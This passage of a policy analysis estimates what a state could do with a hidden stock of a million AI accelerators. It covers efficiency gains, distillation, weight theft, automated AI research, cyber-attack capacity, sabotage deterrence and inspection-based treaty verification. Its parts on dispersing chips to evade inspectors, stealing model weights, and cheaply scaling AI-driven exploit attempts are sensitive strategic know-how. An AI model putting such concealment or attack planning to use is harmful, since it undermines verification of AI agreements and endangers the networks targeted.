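Better algorithms are one way to make up for missing chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at a 3-fold annual fall, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. At 60-fold, three would have been enough.

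The estimates differ this much partly because researchers have few suitable models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that capability for a fixed training budget improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale. It warns that careless use of its method could extrapolate a fivefold saving in one month to a rate of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model, and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

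Efficiency gains also depend on scale. A common estimate of the gain is 22,000-fold over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade could be only 20-fold. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves more compute in larger runs. A hidden stock of one million H100e could train models with well over 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would benefit from nearly all of today's methods, but not from any future ones that help only in runs a hundred times larger.

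When both sides adopt a better algorithm, the ratio between them stays the same. A developer with a tenth of the compute still has a tenth of the compute. The follower does reach each level of capability sooner, but the leader also moves on faster, so each month of delay represents a larger difference in capability. If both sides always have the same methods, the delay is:

**capability lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in training compute × yearly growth in efficiency)**

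The table applies this to a tenfold gap and to the 146-fold gap between a 100-day run on a million H100e and the largest run projected for the start of 2030. It assumes that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag with a 146-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 39 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 23 months |
| 11-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
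| 60-fold | 5 months | 11 months |

The 11-fold row matches the seven-month lag of Chinese models. It probably overstates the effect of better algorithms, because it also includes what followers gain by copying. On these figures, a hidden project more than three years behind in compute would be one to two years behind in capability. If it set aside half its chips for experiments and spread the rest over 44 sites, the lag would be 14 to 29 months.

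### When the follower gains more

A follower can close the gap only with something that helps it more than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better algorithms will help a follower more, because large companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Copying the large companies' methods works better. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

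Large companies also copy from small ones, so Epoch AI does not expect copying to make up for a tenfold gap. A covert project would have an advantage in copying, because it could read everything its rivals published while publishing nothing itself. But it would still have to repeat their training runs, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime.

Distillation from a stronger model more clearly helps followers. Epoch AI thinks it could cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It does not take much data, as researchers have distilled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. A fivefold saving would shrink the 146-fold gap to 29-fold. With efficiency growing threefold a year, that would cut the lag from 23 months to 15.

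The savings have limits. On AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why the Chinese model Kimi K3 did poorly at exploiting software flaws. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up. To get ahead, the developer would need its own methods or more compute.

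Stealing a model's weights would close the training gap at once. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He adds that nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A state with stolen weights could use its hidden chips to run the model or train it further.

### Running copies of an existing model

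Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett says that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs 13 of them to hold its weights, or about 16 to leave some memory for computation. A million H100s could therefore hold 62,500 copies.

Each copy can serve many users or AI agents at once. If each handled 32 agents, the stock would run two million. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the total would be 100 million tokens a second, or 100 per chip. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, that is only about 0.4% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. Memory is the tighter limit, both how fast the chips can read from it and how much of each agent's work they can store there, so the number of agents could be several times higher or lower. With a model ten times as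 large, the stock would run around 200,000.

Cybersecurity tests give an idea of what this capacity could do. AISI estimates that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. At 100 million tokens a second, the hidden million H100e could run 86,400 attempts of that size a day, while a thousand H100e could run 86. These attempts would not necessarily succeed. The open-weight models AISI tested stalled before the end of the attack, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

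A small budget is already enough to develop real exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Automating AI research

The hidden chips could also run AI systems that do AI research. Two million agents would far outnumber the roughly 5,000 technical employees of the leading AI companies, but running them all would leave no chips for experiments or training. Developers short of compute already face this trade-off. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

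The project could overcome a large deficit if its research fed on itself, with each improvement making the AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. Tadepalli models when this could happen with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI systems have to take over more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up the rest. They also have to become more efficient, or the same chips will supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Tadepalli measures both with a rate of return, which has to exceed one. For efficiency it is:

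**efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort**

From recent data, Tadepalli estimates the two growth rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, which gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of all the research done so far would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going. He puts the return from taking over more tasks at 3.45, well above one. However, both 95% intervals extend below one, and both returns exceed one in 49% of his simulations. He says the data are too uncertain to treat this share as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

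Other estimates of the returns to software research are also mostly close to one, ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, although one study allows for values as high as 4. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so better measurements of efficiency would help settle the question more than any other data.

The model does not consider shortages of compute for training or for experiments, which are two of the most serious obstacles for a covert project. Its condition for an explosion also does not include the number of chips. If an explosion is possible with a million H100e, it is also possible with 100 million, and the larger project would move faster. In an open race, automated research would therefore probably widen the leader's advantage, as Epoch AI also expects. It could help the hidden side win only if that side's rivals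 were holding back.

Even if the visible side stood still, a covert project would need far more research than the field has done so far to make up a 146-fold deficit. If training became more efficient at the same rate as Tadepalli's measure, with returns of 1.07, it would need about 100 times as much. His interval for efficiency runs from 0.45, which would require about 65,000 times as much, to 2.52, which would require seven times as much. The evidence gives no reason to expect a covert project to catch up this way by 2030, though it does not rule it out.

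### The same million chips in three situations

The table compares one million hidden H100e with the compute their owner's rivals could use. It assumes that American companies will still own about 70% of the world's compute at the start of 2030 and that the world stock grows along the slower of the two paths considered earlier. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Situation | Compute rivals could use for training | Hidden million as a share of it |
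|---|---|---|
| Open race, end of 2025 | 14 million H100e | 7% |
| Open race, start of 2030 | 230 million H100e | 0.4% |
| Agreement that permits training on a tenth of those chips | 23 million H100e | 4% |
| Agreement that leaves a million visible H100e in the world | 1 million H100e | 100% |

In an open race, a million H100e would add a little over a third to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has. By the formula above, a third more compute is worth three to six weeks of progress. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China is similar to what xAI alone had at the end of 2025. A hidden stock of Huawei chips would deliver less than its nominal compute. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. A nominal million H100e of 910Cs would therefore perform like about 780,000 H100s.

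The hidden chips would do more for China if it gave them to its public companies. A separate, secret project with a million H100e in 2030 would be 11 to 23 months behind the frontier, while Chinese models have on average been seven months behind, so the state would end up with a worse model than the ones its companies sell.

If an agreement slowed visible progress, the hidden project might catch up. Suppose the agreement began in January 2029, when a year-long run on a million H100e would use about an eighth as much compute as the largest earlier run. If the hidden project's methods became 3 times as compute-efficient each year, it could match the best earlier model with that much compute after about two years of progress. If they became 60 times as efficient each year, it would need six months of progress.

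Whether the covert project then took the lead would depend on how much progress the agreement allowed. If the visible projects' combined gains from chips and algorithms came to 2-fold a year, a covert project improving 3-fold a year would need about five years to catch up, and it would never catch up if the visible projects also improved 3-fold. The covert project would struggle to sustain even a 3-fold rate by itself, since today's gains come from researchers all over the world. It could use whatever they published, but so could its rivals. This is one reason the AI Futures Project expects such a project to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence.

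Under an agreement that stopped all training, the covert project could take the lead with any improvement on the best existing model. But the lead might not last once its rivals found out. If they still had 100 million H100e of visible chips and could quickly return them to training, they could repeat a year of the project's computation in less than four days, plus the time needed to prepare the run.

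Dismantling the visible chips would remove that reserve. If only a million visible chips were left, a hidden million would equal everyone else's stock combined, and rebuilding would take years because the factories might be gone too. Barnett mentions a less drastic last resort of switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm that they have no power. A state with a hidden million could then run two million agents while nobody else could legally run any, but its rivals could switch their chips back on.

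### Whether a lead would be decisive

People who think total compute decides the race have a good case when they compare countries over several years. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that compute is the only foundation of the American lead, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Even on aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production, it expects the company to make only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. On this view, a million hidden accelerators would be a small part of total compute, in which China is already behind.

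The short lag of Chinese models is the main evidence against this view. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that publishing its models lets China innovate close to the frontier despite having much less compute. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. But Chinese companies could learn from the leaders' models and papers, so their lag of several months is weak evidence of how a project would do if its rivals kept their best models to themselves.

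Others think that modest compute is enough for decisive military or cyber uses. The low cost of the Firefox attacks supports this view, as does the small number of chips needed to run a model. AISI's tests cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. If an attack that mattered took only a thousand chips, inspectors would have little hope of finding them, and a state would not need to hide a million. It could use a small part of its visible chips and hide only what it used them for.

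Cheap attacks may not be decisive, however, because defenders can use the same models, and often better ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A large hidden stock of accelerators would help an attacker most when success depends on making many attempts in a short time, and less when the model can't carry out a crucial step at all.

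Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* doubts that either country could turn a technical lead into a lasting advantage, and criticises the belief that the United States can "lock in" its position through chips, cloud computing and better models. It expected China to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within months, and argues that China competes mainly by deploying cheap models. The Chinese government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach over 70% of the economy by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. China also controls many of the minerals, magnets and batteries that go into robots.

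If Rhodium Group is right, hidden chips are a poor investment because a state cannot use them openly across its economy. The argument is most convincing for economic competition between two countries with similar models. It is weaker if automated research starts to accelerate or a new model makes a surprise attack possible, because a lead of a few months could then have lasting effects. A covert project would be most dangerous in those circumstances, which nobody has yet observed.

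### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that feared a rival's lead might try to sabotage the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. Each state would refrain from trying because it expected this response.

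Hidden chips weaken that threat, because a state has to know about a project before it can disrupt it. Attacking only the known sites would also leave the covert project relatively stronger. If a rival held a million H100e at 44 sites and an attack destroyed half the chips, the rest could still complete the same training run in twice the time. An attack after the run would be even less effective, since a copy of the finished model could survive anywhere. Sabotage through people, suppliers or software might not require knowing the exact location of every site, but it would require some access to the project.

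Critics of the proposal doubt that states could agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, or recognise one in time. They also worry that strikes on data centres could lead to war. Barnett, who treats force as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, says leaders might be unwilling to commit to using it. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also act against a violator.

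The threat of sabotage could also encourage concealment. States that expect attacks on large, visible data centres have a reason to scatter their chips or put them underground, even if they don't plan to break any agreement. Rivals who found a concealed site might take it for an offensive project. A government that could not locate the real project might attack an ordinary classified data centre by mistake.

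### What a rival believes

Beliefs about a rival's AI can change quickly even when the models are public. In April 2026, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index. Many American officials and AI leaders still took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models in front-end coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had reset the race overnight.

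Later results were less dramatic. Kimi K3 was well behind American models at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI had to base the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Experts disagree this much about a model that anyone can test, so they are likely to disagree more about one they have never seen.

A government that suspects its rival of hiding chips may refuse an agreement even if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose that it would gain from an agreement if both sides complied and lose if only the rival cheated. On average, signing is worthwhile only if:

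**believed chance of cheating < gain ÷ (gain + loss)**

If the loss would be four times as large as the gain, the government should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below 20%. Suppose its estimate starts at 30%, and inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding a hidden stock if one existed. If they searched and found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 18%, and the government could sign. If their chance of finding one were only 10%, the estimate would fall only to about 28%. Better inspections can therefore make an agreement possible even when the rival has hidden nothing.

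An honest state cannot solve this problem by declaring its chips, because a cheating state would make the same declaration. Barnett points out that even the possibility of secret research programmes raises this difficulty, since other states need evidence that there are none. Military data centres make the problem worse, because a rival may treat even a legitimate refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of cheating.

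Fear that a rival is hiding chips can also lead a state to hide its own. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile compute before it takes effect. A government that believes its rival is doing this has a reason to do the same, as insurance. Without an agreement, it may instead openly build more data centres and release models sooner, as the United States built more missiles in response to the supposed missile gap. Its rival would see only the build-up and might respond with one of its own.
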